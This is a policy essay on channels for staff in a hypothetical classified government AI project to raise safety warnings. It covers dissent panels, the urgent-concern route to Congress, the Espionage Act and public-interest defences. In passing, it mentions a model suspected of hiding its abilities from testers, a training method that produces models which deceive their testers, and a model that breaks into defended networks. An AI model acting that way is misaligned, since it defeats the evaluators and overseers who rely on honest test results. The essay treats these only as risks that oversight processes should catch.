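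Hastings-Woodhouse did not set deadlines for the panel, specify whether its findings would bind the project's leaders, or name the body that would hear appeals. Elsewhere in the study she recommended a board of technical experts with legal authority over major decisions, and that board would be a natural choice to hear appeals. If they went to the project director instead, the person responsible for the schedule would make the final decision. The panel's advice does not need to be binding if a director who rejects it has to sign a written explanation that goes to the board the same day.

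### The evaluator's case, day by day

Suppose the evaluator finds her result on Tuesday, March 2, 2027, and the milestone review is on Thursday, March 4. If the project had copied the NRC's rules, she could not file a non-concurrence, because she works for a contractor. An official who agreed with her and was reviewing the approval document could file one on Wednesday. The answer would arrive between March 18 and March 24 under the NRC's new targets, or on May 25 at the old average of 59 business days. The delay would be tolerable if the project had to wait for the answer before approving the next phase, as the NRC's rules normally require.

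The evaluator herself would have to wait until officials had approved the next phase. If she filed a differing professional opinion on Friday, March 5, she could expect a decision between March 22 and April 5 under the new targets, or in mid-September under the old one. By then the larger training run would have been going for weeks or months. As a contractor, she could not appeal the decision.

The 2025 proposal could work much faster if the project added deadlines to it. The panel would not have to decide at first whether the model was dangerous. It would only have to decide whether the project's written rules required the follow-up test before training continued, and three experts could do that in an afternoon. The case might then go as follows:

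| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 2 | The evaluator finds the result, and her managers postpone the follow-up test |
| Wednesday, March 3 | She files an objection in the morning; the panel meets that afternoon and advises running the test first |
| Thursday, March 4 | The milestone review receives the objection and the panel's advice; the director postpones the next phase and the test begins |
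| Monday, March 8 | The four-day test ends |
| Tuesday, March 9 | The panel reports whether the model crossed the threshold |
| Wednesday, March 10 | The director decides whether to begin the next phase |
| Friday, March 12 | Last day for the evaluator to appeal to the board |
| Tuesday, March 16 | The board decides any appeal |

This might delay the project by six days unnecessarily, but if her managers were wrong about the software fault, the director would find out before starting a much larger training run.

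The timetable depends on the director agreeing on Thursday. A director who rejected the panel's advice would have to sign the explanation, and the evaluator could appeal that afternoon. Even if the board met the following Tuesday, the new training run would already be in its sixth day, unless the rules barred it from starting while the dispute was open.

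## Getting a classified warning to Congress

If the project director rejected the panel's advice and began the next phase anyway, the evaluator would need to reach someone who does not answer to the director. Congress can demand explanations, withhold money and change the law, and the president cannot dismiss its members. But she could not lawfully call a senator's office and describe a classified test. Since 1998, intelligence staff have had a procedure for taking an "urgent concern" to the House and Senate intelligence committees through an inspector general.

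### The 21-day clock and the step without a deadline

Congress wrote the procedure into three statutes, which DeVine compared. One covers the CIA and another covers the intelligence agencies generally. The third, in the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* section, lets staff from any of these agencies go to that inspector general, whose office is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The two best-known disputes arose under the third statute.

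| Step | Who must act | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the complaint appears credible, and send it to the Director | Inspector general | 14 days after the complainant confirms that she wants it to go to Congress |
| Forward it to the intelligence committees, with any comments | Director | 7 days |
| If the inspector general does not find it credible, or passes it on inaccurately: give notice of a plan to contact the committees directly | Complainant, through the inspector general | None |
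| Tell the complainant how to contact the committees securely | Director, through the inspector general | None |
| Tell the complainant about each action taken on the complaint | Inspector general | 3 days after the action |

A credible complaint should reach Congress within 21 days. A complainant whose report fails the credibility test may still go to the committees, but she must first obtain and follow the Director's security guidance. The statute sets no deadline for that guidance and bars courts from reviewing any action by the Director or the inspector general under the procedure. In the meantime, she may tell committee members and their staff that she has filed a complaint and when she filed it, but not what it says.

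The procedure covers employees of intelligence agencies, people on loan to them and their contractors' staff. An evaluator on an NSA contract could use it, but one in a Commerce Department project probably could not unless the president had designated her unit as an intelligence unit. That designation would also remove the unit's civil servants from the protection of the Whistleblower Protection Act. A law that created an AI project should explicitly allow its staff to use the procedure, whichever agency runs it.

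### Whether an AI safety warning is an urgent concern

An urgent concern mainly means a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. It must be a matter of national security and "not a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters". A false statement to Congress about an important fact also counts, as does a reprisal against someone who reported an urgent concern.

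The evaluator has a good argument that her warning qualifies. She need not show that anyone broke the law, because a serious problem is enough. A model that can break into well-defended networks is plainly a matter of national security, and skipping a required test is a deficiency in how the project operates. Any disagreement over whether the model really got into the network is about fact, and the exclusion mentions only disagreements about policy.

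Her managers could reply that every decision to continue training weighs the danger of the model against the danger of falling behind a rival, and that making such trade-offs is the government's job. On this view, she is objecting to the amount of risk the project accepts, and the test result is only her evidence. They could also deny that training a model is an "intelligence activity". That would be hard to argue about a system the NSA is building to analyse intercepted messages, but easier about a general-purpose model that many departments will share.

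The policy objection is strongest against a complaint that asks the project to slow down, and weak against one that sets out a written threshold, a result above it and a missing test. The evaluator should therefore leave her views on the race with China out of her complaint. Some warnings have no written rule to cite, such as a researcher's suspicion that a model has learned to hide its abilities from testers. An inspector general could dismiss that suspicion as a professional disagreement, although it concerns a fact about the model. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that a technical finding about a system's behaviour is not a difference of opinion on policy.

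Credibility may be the bigger obstacle. Inspectors general mostly employ auditors, lawyers and investigators, so they would need technical help to judge the complainant's result. Section 3033 lets the inspector general hire outside experts, but 14 days is a short time to find one and get that person onto the project's access list. Without that help, the office would often be unable to decide whether the complaint was credible, and the complainant would then have to wait for guidance that has no deadline.

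### The 2019 dispute over who decides

In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president in a phone call to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the Intelligence Community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent within his 14-day deadline and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director. Maguire did not forward it to Congress within a week. DeVine recounted that the White House Counsel's Office had told Maguire that much of the complaint was covered by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications from Congress. The Justice Department then advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the president is not a member of the intelligence community and his call was not an intelligence activity.

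Atkinson disagreed and told the committees in September that a complaint existed. Maguire forwarded the complaint on September 25, thirty days after receiving it, once the White House had released its record of the call. The House impeached Trump that December.

In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. The executive branch has still continued to criticize Atkinson. ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), published in April, accused him of exceeding his jurisdiction, interviewing only four people and relying on second-hand accounts. Part of that criticism applies to the law rather than to Atkinson, since a 14-day review is meant to establish whether a complaint appears credible, not whether it is true. An AI evaluator with her own test logs would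 be less open to the charge of hearsay.

The 2022 change would also prevent a lawyer outside the inspector general's office from ruling that a training run was not an intelligence activity, but it left the Director in control of security guidance.

### The 257 days of the 2025 complaint

The next major dispute was about a complaint against the Director herself, Tulsi Gabbard. An intelligence employee alleged that, for political reasons, distribution of a highly classified report had been limited and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from the complainant's lawyers, contains a detailed chronology.

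The complainant sent the inspector general's office a one-page narrative in mid-April 2025 and completed the complaint on May 21. On June 4 the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, concluded that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she could not determine whether they appeared credible. On June 6 the complainant learned of this and asked for guidance on contacting the committees. Johnson's office passed on the request that day and repeated it at least monthly.

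On June 9, after receiving new evidence, Johnson found that the first allegation did not appear credible. She still could not assess the second. According to the lawyers, their client did not learn of this finding until the following February, despite the rule that complainants must be told of each action within three days.

The complaint reached congressional leaders on February 2, 2026, about eight and a half months after May 21. The Wall Street Journal revealed the dispute that day. The Daily Beast's *Tulsi Gabbard Whistleblower Hits Her With Ultimatum Over Secret Complaint* reported that the Director's office also gave the inspector general guidance that day for sending the complaint to Congress. The timing suggests that publicity hastened the guidance, although the office may already have been preparing it.

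Gabbard called the accusation that she had hidden the complaint "a blatant lie". In the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, she said she had never held it and had first seen it in January, when she reviewed it to prepare the guidance. She blamed the complainant for putting very sensitive intelligence in the complaint. The lawyers replied that the original page contained none, and that the inspector general's investigators had asked for the classified evidence.

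Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’* reported that Christopher Fox, who became inspector general in October 2025, attributed the delay to the complexity of the classified material, that autumn's government shutdown and the change of inspector general. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reported that Fox raised the matter with Gabbard in December, and that she told him she had not known of the request and would provide guidance as soon as practicable. Fox also wrote that he would not have classed the complaint as urgent himself, but had to respect his predecessor's decision.

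Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said the law required Gabbard to send the complaint within 21 days. She replied that the deadline applies only to complaints that are both urgent and credible. Her reading is probably the better one, because Congress would hardly have needed a separate route for complaints that fail that test if the Director had to forward them anyway. Some of the statute's wording does support Warner. It tells the inspector general to decide "whether" a complaint appears credible and then to transmit it, which could include complaints found not credible.

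That defence doesn't explain the missing guidance, which the law required whether or not the complaint was credible. The Director's general counsel, Jack Dever, answered that the statute sets no timeline for providing the guidance. The complainant's lawyers conceded that he might be "technically correct" but argued that no reasonable person would think the time unlimited. They threatened to sue, but the bar on judicial review would have been a serious obstacle.

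### What Congress saw, and what has happened since

The inspector general delivered the complaint by hand to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. They could read a heavily redacted copy but had to return it and could not take notes. Klepper (2026), in *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*, reported that the two Republican committee chairmen dismissed the complaint within days, and that one of them called it an effort by the president's critics to undermine his policies. The committees' senior Democrats said they still had questions.

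The leaders also asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint. According to *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, the Director's office refused to provide an unredacted copy, citing executive privilege. Warner and Representative Jim Himes wrote that they knew of no precedent for claiming the privilege over an intelligence report, and asked whether the president himself had made the claim. A president has a plausible interest in protecting candid advice from his staff, but it's harder to see how that covers intelligence about other people's conversations, which the press had said the report contained.

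On February 24 the complainant still had no guidance on meeting the committees, and nobody appears to have announced its arrival since. By June an acting director had replaced Gabbard. Warner and Himes cautioned the new director against making lasting decisions on staff or declassification (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes*). In November Himes told Reuters that analysts were hesitant to write about topics they thought might be controversial, and Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, were preparing to investigate how the administration had handled the spy agencies (The Jerusalem Post, *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*).

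The complaint may well have been weak. Johnson, whom Gabbard had not chosen, rejected one of its two allegations, and Fox doubted its urgency. But the delay did not depend on the complaint's merits. A well-founded warning that an inspector general could not assess would have been delayed just as long, and inspectors general are especially likely to be unable to assess a warning about AI safety.

### How far inspectors general are independent

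The whole procedure passes through the inspector general, who works under the Director's general supervision. The statute allows the Director to stop any of the inspector general's investigations to protect vital national security interests, but the Director must explain the decision to the committees within seven days. Compartmentation alone does not justify denying the inspector general access to documents. Only the president can remove the inspector general, and must first give the committees 30 days' notice and detailed reasons.

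This protection has proved easy to get around. In April 2020 Trump told Congress that he was removing Atkinson because he had lost confidence in him, and put him on leave at once, so Atkinson did not run the office during the 30-day notice period. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring "case-specific" reasons for removal and restricting the use of leave. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Defense Department's, without notifying Congress. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate anyone, because the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

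After that ruling, the notice rule seems to do more to make the president explain a removal than to prevent one. An inspector general who forwards an embarrassing complaint about an AI project could be out of office a month later, or sooner if the president ignored the rule again.

A Director can also influence the inspector general's office without removing anyone. On May 9, 2025, twelve days before the complainant finished the complaint, Gabbard placed an adviser, Dennis Kirk, in the office, though he continued to report to her. Representative Stephen Lynch (2025) wrote to Johnson to ask whether her office was still independent. Gabbard's spokeswoman said Kirk was there as part of the transition team and had found "overwhelming and intentional politicization". Fox, the next inspector general, had been a senior adviser to the Director, according to his ODNI biography. None of this proves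 that anyone interfered with the complaint, and Fox did send it to Congress when he could have tried to reopen his predecessor's finding, but it would give a frightened employee reason to wonder who would read her report.

Inspectors general must notify the committees immediately if they cannot resolve a difference with the Director that affects their duties, and they need no permission to do so. Atkinson relied on this rule in 2019. After a few requests went unanswered in 2025, his successors could arguably have done the same and told the committees that summer that the guidance was missing.

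### Congressional access to a secret project

Members of Congress have access to secrets by virtue of their office, without needing security clearances. Their staff need clearances, and in practice the executive branch decides who may access compartmented information. The law lets the president limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to the Gang of Eight. Fox wrote that the intelligence behind the 2025 complaint would ordinarily have gone to those eight only in a spoken briefing.

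This practice works for a secret that a legislator can understand in a sentence, such as the name of a country or a source. It works badly for an AI warning, because checking one requires reading the logs, asking how the testers configured the network and comparing the result with earlier models. Eight busy politicians with a redacted document and no notes could not do that, so they would tend to rely on the project's own briefing or their view of the complainant's motives. In February 2026, the members who read the complaint divided largely by party.

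A complaint could also go to the wrong committee. The urgent-concern procedure sends complaints to the intelligence committees, but if the Defense Department ran the AI project as a special access program, the armed services and appropriations committees would normally oversee it. For some of these programs, the secretary of defense may share the details only with each committee's chairman and senior minority member. The intelligence committees might then receive a warning about a project they had never heard of.

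Other committees sometimes take up a case themselves. In May 2026 a CIA officer, James Erdman, testified before the Senate's homeland security committee that intelligence staff had obscured the origins of COVID-19 and that the agency had refused lawful oversight. Senator Chuck Grassley (2026), who had raised his own concerns about the pandemic's origins, followed up in a letter to Fox. It helps a whistleblower if a powerful senator already shares their concern, and an evaluator with an unfamiliar technical result may not have that advantage.

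### Repairs and what they would cost

**Automatic forwarding.** Congress could require the inspector general to send every complaint to the committees on day 21, whatever he thinks of it, along with his finding and the Director's comments. Under this rule, the committees would have received the 2025 complaint on June 11. They would also receive more weak complaints, and the agency would have less time to remove details that could expose a source. Putting the most sensitive evidence in a separate annex, with its own short deadline, would reduce that risk.

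The executive branch would also raise a constitutional objection. When President Clinton signed the 1998 law, he reserved his authority to control the disclosure of classified information to Congress, although the law's findings state that Congress has a "need to know" of alleged wrongdoing in the executive branch. Courts have not settled the question, so an automatic deadline might fail when a president most wants to stop a complaint.

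The easiest fix would be for the Director to publish standing instructions, inside the classified system, that tell staff which secure room to use, who may carry a document and which committee employees can receive it. General instructions cannot cover every compartment, but an AI project would know its compartments from the start and could write instructions for each. The project should not be allowed to begin classified work until it has written them.

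The statutes for the CIA and several other agencies already let an agency head with a conflict of interest return a complaint, which then goes to the committees through a higher official. But the agency head decides whether a conflict exists, and section 3033 has no such route for a complaint about the Director of National Intelligence. The Freedom of the Press Foundation objected that the whole system depends on trusting that one official. Congress could let the inspector general issue the guidance on contacting the committees securely whenever the complaint names the Director or the Director has not answered within seven days. An inspector general might misjudge how sensitive some material is, but everyone receiving it would be cleared to read secrets of that kind.

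**Cleared lawyers.** Dever warned the 2025 complainant's lawyers that they or their client might break the law by mishandling classified information. One of them was Mark Zaid, whose clearance Trump had revoked and a judge had restored. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Appeals Revival of Whistleblower Lawyer's Clearance* reported that Zaid had been authorised to see secrets case by case, so the government could control what he saw in each one. The government has appealed the judge's ruling.

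A court could choose a panel of lawyers and have them cleared before any dispute began. The court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance already appoints outside advisers from such a panel. Each extra person with access adds some risk of a leak. A lawyer who depends on a clearance for a living may also be reluctant to antagonise the agency that grants it, so judges should decide who stays on the panel.

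Each committee could have two or three cleared AI specialists with standing access to the project's compartments, so that they could read a test log without waiting for permission. They would be hard to recruit, because AI companies pay far more than Congress does, and their knowledge would soon be out of date. Committees could borrow people from the national laboratories for a year or two at a time, as long as nobody reviewed a project run by their own employer. Foreign spies would also target these specialists, which is a fair reason to have only a few of them, but not to go without them.

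### The evaluator's complaint

Suppose the evaluator works on an NSA contract, so the procedure covers her. On Wednesday, March 3, 2027, the day before the milestone review, she files a complaint with the Intelligence Community's inspector general and confirms that she wants Congress to see it. She may tell the committees the same day that she has filed a complaint.

If the inspector general finds her complaint credible, he has until March 17 to send it to the Director, who has until March 24 to forward it to Congress. By then, the larger training run would have been going for almost three weeks. If the inspector general cannot tell whether the model crossed the threshold, she will need the Director's guidance. If her complaint moved at the pace of the 2025 one, her warning would then reach congressional leaders on November 15.

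Automatic forwarding and standing guidance would remove the long delay, but a 21-day limit is still far too slow for her. A project with short training phases needs an emergency track. If a complaint alleges that a required test is missing and that the next phase will start within two weeks, the inspector general could have 48 hours to check whether the rules require the test and whether the logs show that anyone ran it. He would not have to judge how dangerous the model is. The committees would receive the complaint on Friday, March 5, the day after the review.

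A committee specialist could read the logs that afternoon and say whether a software fault was a likely explanation. The chairman and the senior member of the other party could then call the project director and ask why the project had skipped a four-day test. A director who expected that call might decide to run the test first. But neither lawmaker could order the director to stop the training run, and cutting off its funding would take an act of Congress.

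## Deciding what staff may say in public

Suppose it is Friday, March 5, 2027, the day after the milestone review. The larger training run has begun, nobody has run the four-day test, and Congress has not acted. The evaluator could go to prison for telling a reporter only that a model the government is training has crossed a danger threshold and that the project has skipped a test its own rules require.

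### The case for keeping quiet

Her sentence contains no weights or code, but a foreign government would still find it useful. It would confirm that a model can reach this level of skill, and a rival that had doubted this might then spend more on its own model. It would also give spies a reason to target this data centre and its staff. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that power them from foreign adversaries. A public warning that these were poorly guarded would help a thief most of all. If she explained how the model got into the network, criminals could try the same method before anyone had fixed the flaw.

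She is also badly placed to judge the harm. She knows her own compartment, but not what foreign spies have already learned or which other secret work depends on the same flaw. Harmless facts can be damaging when combined, and the classification rules let officials classify a collection for that reason. Her result may also come from a software fault. Colleagues can correct a false alarm inside the project, but a rival who reads about it may speed up its own work because of an error.

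The risk grows with the number of people who can decide to publish. If each of several hundred employees can publish whenever they think it wise, the one who most underestimates the harm will decide for everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. Employees therefore have good reason to consult others first, if the project lets them.

### The case against secrecy

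Secrecy also hides mistakes. The officials who decide whether the skipped test is a secret may work for the project that skipped it, just as the officers who classified Szilard's petition worked for the programme it criticised. If they classify it, outside researchers cannot run the test or spot the fault, and the people an escaped model would harm cannot object to the risk.

A government should sometimes want its rivals to hear about a danger. If a common training method produces models that deceive their testers, a rival that uses the method without knowing this endangers everyone, including the country that kept the finding secret. This argument is much weaker for a finding about hacking skills, which the rival might try to copy.

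Nobody can take back a public warning, so it should be a last resort. But official channels can fail, as they did for the intelligence employee whose 2025 complaint took 257 days to reach congressional leaders. DeVine noted that employees who lack confidence in the official process may be more likely to go around it and compromise classified information.

The two cases mostly concern different information, so they conflict less than they seem to. Secrecy is easy to defend for weights, methods of attack and detailed test results, but much harder for the bare fact that a project skipped a test or that someone objected.

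### What the Espionage Act forbids

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime for someone with lawful access to national defence information to wilfully give it to a person not entitled to receive it. The maximum sentence is ten years for each offence. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023) explains that the Act's main section applies whether or not the information is marked as classified. The Supreme Court has read "national defense" broadly enough to include "related activities of national preparedness", which would easily cover an AI model that breaks into networks. Prosecutors must show that the government held the information closely and that its release could do damage. Courts usually accept the government's word on this, although a classification marking does not settle the question.

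Handing over a document is easier to prosecute than talking. If the evaluator described her result aloud, prosecutors would have to prove that she had reason to believe the information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. They would not have to prove this if she handed over the test log. Even for spoken disclosures, one judge held that jurors could largely infer it from the information's being classified. The law still makes it riskier to give a reporter evidence that an expert could use to check her claim.

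A staff member's reason for leaking classified information would not protect her. Samuel Morison, a US naval intelligence analyst, gave satellite photographs of a Soviet ship to the British magazine Jane's Defence Weekly. He said he wanted Americans to see the Soviet threat, while the government said he wanted money and a job. A jury convicted him in 1985, and an appeals court held that good intentions would not have excused him. President Clinton later pardoned him. Mulligan and Elsea found that no one has ever won an acquittal on the ground that the public interest justified a leak. The laws that protect intelligence staff from reprisal also do not cover giving classified information to the media.

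### Secrecy agreements and review before publication

Everyone with a clearance signs Standard Form 312, a promise never to give classified information to an unauthorised person. Federal law requires the form to include a whistleblower notice stating that the agreement does not override employees' existing rights to communicate with Congress or to report wrongdoing and danger to an inspector general or the Special Counsel. The notice can reassure an employee who fears that the form forbids all reports, but it lists only official recipients and gives her no right to speak to the press.

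People who join an intelligence compartment sign a second agreement, Form 4414, which imposes prepublication review. Even after they leave, they must submit anything they write about the compartment's work to the agency before they show it to someone without access. The Supreme Court enforced a similar agreement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The Court let the government take all his earnings from the book, even though the government did not argue that it contained secrets.

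An appeals court held in 1972 that reviewers may remove only classified information, so an employee remains free in principle to criticise a project in general terms. Form 4414 gives the agency up to 30 working days to respond. If the evaluator submitted her sentence on March 5, the answer could come as late as April 16, six weeks after the larger training run began. Cuts would also affect her more than they would the author of a book, because removing two facts from her sentence would leave her with nothing to publish.

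### The rule against hiding mistakes

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still bans classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, relied on the order when it issued new appeal procedures in August 2026.

An official can usually find a better reason for secrecy than embarrassment. News of the missing test would embarrass the project's director, but it might also help a rival work out how the project tests its models. Even if the evaluator thinks embarrassment is the only reason, she is not allowed to publish first and argue afterwards. She has to challenge the classification through her agency, which the order requires to give her an impartial review and protect her from retribution.

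A separate regulation gives the agency 60 days to answer, and after 120 days without an answer she can appeal to an interagency panel. The panel's decisions bind the whole government unless the president overturns them, so it has more power than the panels that review reprisals against intelligence staff. It is also badly overloaded. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) put the panel's backlog at over 1,200 appeals, more than half of them there because an agency had missed a deadline.

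An agency head may also release properly classified information if the public interest outweighs the damage. The order leaves this decision to the official's discretion and creates no right to challenge it in court. This discretion can also lead to careless releases. In July 2026 Trump said that Bill Pulte, one of his officials, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. A former official warned that someone who did not care about ruining cyber exploits or getting people killed "could declassify a lot" (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). In an AI project, leaders with this power could publish reassuring test results and keep alarming ones secret.

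### Why a company's promise is not enough

The right-to-warn letter's last principle protects staff who go public after other processes fail. A company can adopt this principle because the secrets are its own. According to AIWI, Daniel Kokotajlo was still bound by confidentiality obligations from when he joined OpenAI, even after he refused its exit agreement. OpenAI could have released him from those obligations.

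In a classified project, the evaluator's employer could promise not to sue or dismiss her, but it could not release her from the Espionage Act or protect her clearance. If the letter's exception for trade secrets were replaced with one for classified information, safety staff could say little in public, because most of what they know about the model would be classified. To adopt the letter's principle on public disclosure, the government would have to change its own rules, and probably the criminal law.

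### The prosecution of Thomas Drake

Thomas Drake became a senior executive at the NSA in August 2001. He came to believe that the agency was wasting money on Trailblazer, a programme for analysing intercepted communications. In September 2002, three former NSA officials and a former congressional staff member complained about the programme to the Pentagon's inspector general, according to OpEdNews. Drake was not among them, but he assisted with an inspector general's audit and emailed his concerns to the NSA's director. He contacted a reporter at the Baltimore Sun only after taking these steps, according to *Defendant's Sentencing Memorandum* by his public defenders, Wyda and Boardman (2011).

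The FBI searched Thomas Drake's home in November 2007, and he soon lost his clearance. In April 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten counts. Smithsonian Magazine's *Leaks and the Law* lists five under the Espionage Act, four of making false statements to the FBI and one of obstruction. Prosecutors accused him in the Espionage Act counts of keeping classified documents. Aftergood's *Settlement Reached in Thomas Drake “Leak” Case* (2011) notes that they also suspected him of leaking secrets to the press, which he denied, but never charged him with it.

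The case collapsed days before trial. Much of the information turned out to be unclassified or already public, and the judge rejected the government's proposed substitutes for secret evidence. In June 2011 Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of an NSA computer. The Department of Justice's *Former NSA Senior Executive Pleads Guilty to Unauthorized Access of Government Computer* (2011) emphasised his admission that he had taken information from classified systems for someone with no right to it. His lawyers maintained that the offence did not involve mishandling classified information.

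The prosecutor asked for a $50,000 fine to "send a message" to other employees. Judge Richard Bennett refused and sentenced Drake to a year of probation and 240 hours of community service. *Handling of Drake Leak Case was “Unconscionable,” Court Said* (Aftergood, 2011) reports that Bennett called the two and a half years between the search and the indictment "unconscionable". By the time he was sentenced, Drake had paid a private lawyer more than $82,000. He was five years short of qualifying for a federal pension and was working in an Apple store.

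Drake had received some hearing, since the inspector general examined NSA programmes, and he admitted breaking a rule. But the message the prosecutor wanted to send had probably reached his colleagues long before the sentencing. Drake's lawyers wrote that friends in the intelligence agencies had dropped him for fear of retribution.

### Proposals for a public-interest defence

Reformers want defendants to be able to argue in court that a disclosure did more good than harm. The most detailed standard is the *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), known as the Tshwane Principles. Twenty-two organisations, including Amnesty International, contributed to it. The principles are not legally binding, but they would protect some public disclosures from prosecution and provide a defence for others.

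In 2014 Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler proposed a defence that would also cover the exposure of serious institutional error. In March 2026 Representative Rashida Tlaib of Michigan introduced the *Daniel Ellsberg Press Freedom and Whistleblower Protection Act of 2026*. Canada has had a narrow defence in its secrecy law since 2001.

| Proposal or law | What the disclosure must concern | Must the person try official routes first? | How harm counts |
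|---|---|---|---|
| Tshwane Principles, full protection | Wrongdoing, including dangers to public health and safety | Yes, except where she reasonably fears retaliation or a cover-up, no official body exists, or the danger is serious and imminent | She must reasonably believe that the public interest outweighs it |
| Tshwane Principles, defence | Anything of sufficient public interest | No, but an attempt helps her | The court weighs it against the public interest |
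| Benkler | Substantial lawbreaking, or substantial systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance | Not one of the main elements | She must take care to avoid substantial harm that outweighs the benefit |
| Tlaib's bill | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger | No | Not considered |
| Canadian law | A crime by an official | Yes, unless speaking is necessary to prevent death or serious injury | The court weighs it against the public interest |

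The evaluator would have an arguable case for full protection under the Tshwane Principles. She reported the problem internally, but the time allowed for an answer would probably not have run out by March 5, so she would need to show an imminent danger or a real risk of retaliation. She would also have to limit her disclosure to what was reasonably necessary. Her one sentence might meet that condition, but the full test log probably would not. Canadian law would not help her unless skipping the test was a crime.

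The Tshwane Principles generally oppose criminal penalties for public disclosures, but they set conditions for countries that keep such penalties. The penalties should cover only narrow categories of information, such as nuclear weapons data, codes and "intellectual property in which the government has an ownership interest", where disclosure could harm national security. The intellectual property category would include the weights of a government-owned model. If a contractor owned the model, a drafter would have to add its weights to the list.

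Tlaib's bill gives more protection to the person who speaks. Prosecutors would have to prove a specific intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and the defendant could explain her purpose to the jury. But the bill is looser about what she reveals, because the defence doesn't limit how much she may disclose. Someone who published a model's weights to prove the model was dangerous could invoke it as readily as someone who published a single sentence. The defence also applies only to charges under two sections of the Espionage Act, so prosecutors could still bring other charges. Drake pleaded guilty under a computer crime law, and prosecutors have charged other leakers with stealing government property.

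Opponents of reform have long argued that looser rules would put sensitive information at risk, as Watershed Voice reported in *During Sunshine Week, Tlaib pushes bill to strengthen press and whistleblower protections* (2026). Senator Ben Cardin once proposed making leaks easier to prosecute, though he also wanted to preserve public debate, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *The Public Interest Defense*, an article in a Northwestern University law journal, counters that the personal consequences of leaking already deter frivolous claims. Those consequences must deter many sound warnings too. A defence that depended on how little the person revealed would address more of the opponents' concern.

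A jury would rule on any such defence long after the disclosure, when nobody could recover the secret, and the evaluator would have to act without knowing the verdict. Even an acquittal would not restore her clearance or her savings.

Congress does not seem close to passing one. The Intercept (2022) observed that attempts to reform the Espionage Act had never made much progress. Tulsi Gabbard proposed a similar measure in 2020, when she was in the House, but it did not advance, according to The Dissenter's *US Congresswoman Tlaib Reintroduces Amendment To Reform Espionage Act*. Tlaib offered her defence again in June 2026, in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. A government-run AI project should therefore have ways to inform the public without anyone risking prison.

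### Four ways to inform the public without a leak

Publishing numbers would reveal the least. Each year the project could state how many objections staff had filed, how many it had answered late and how often someone had halted work, and a rival would learn almost nothing. The government already lets companies report how many national security demands for data they receive, but in bands as wide as 0 to 499. Such bands would be useless for a project with ten objections a year, so it should publish exact figures. These would not show the public whether an objection was serious, but the project would struggle to justify a large number of late answers.

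The project could also let employees tell the public that they have objected, without saying why, as the urgent-concern procedure already lets them tell the intelligence committees. An approved public statement might read, "I filed a technical safety objection on March 3, and the project has not resolved it." AIWI reported that Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who represented the letter's signers, compared a right to warn to having fire alarms in schools. Like an alarm, such a statement could alert people before they know what the problem is.

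But the statement would identify her to foreign spies as someone with access, so an oversight board might publish it without her name. Staff could not use it at all if the project's existence were secret. The project could limit it to technical objections that had gone unanswered past their deadline, to discourage people from using it to continue a policy argument they had lost. The public might still ignore it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he could not give details. Few people understood what he meant until Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013.

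An unclassified summary of each milestone review would be more informative. Executive Order 13526 already tells officials to put classified details in a separate addendum, where practicable, if those details are only a small part of the document. The project could publish a page stating how many safety tests its rules required, how many it had finished and whether the director had waived any. The public could then see whether the project had begun a new phase with a test missing. Because the page would also tell rivals that the phase had begun, the project might delay it by a month or two and omit the names of the tests.

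The project's managers should not have final approval of the summary, since they might again call a test "ongoing" when nobody had started it. Under the Tshwane Principles, an independent oversight body would write its own public reports, and the agency could raise security concerns about the text but not veto it. The executive branch would probably resist giving an outside body that power. The interagency appeals panel could settle disputes over the text instead, if it had a separate, faster procedure for them.

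A fast declassification review would allow the most disclosure, because it would let an employee publish a particular finding. She would write a page that left out methods, targets and details of the model's design. A reviewer outside the project would then have five working days to clear the page, redact it or refuse it in writing. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the page would go to the oversight board and the congressional committees. It should not go automatically to the public, because an overworked reviewer could then release instructions for an attack just by missing the deadline. The reviewer could also clear the page for a smaller audience. For example, if the model had exploited a flaw in widely used software, the company that could fix it should be told well before anyone else.

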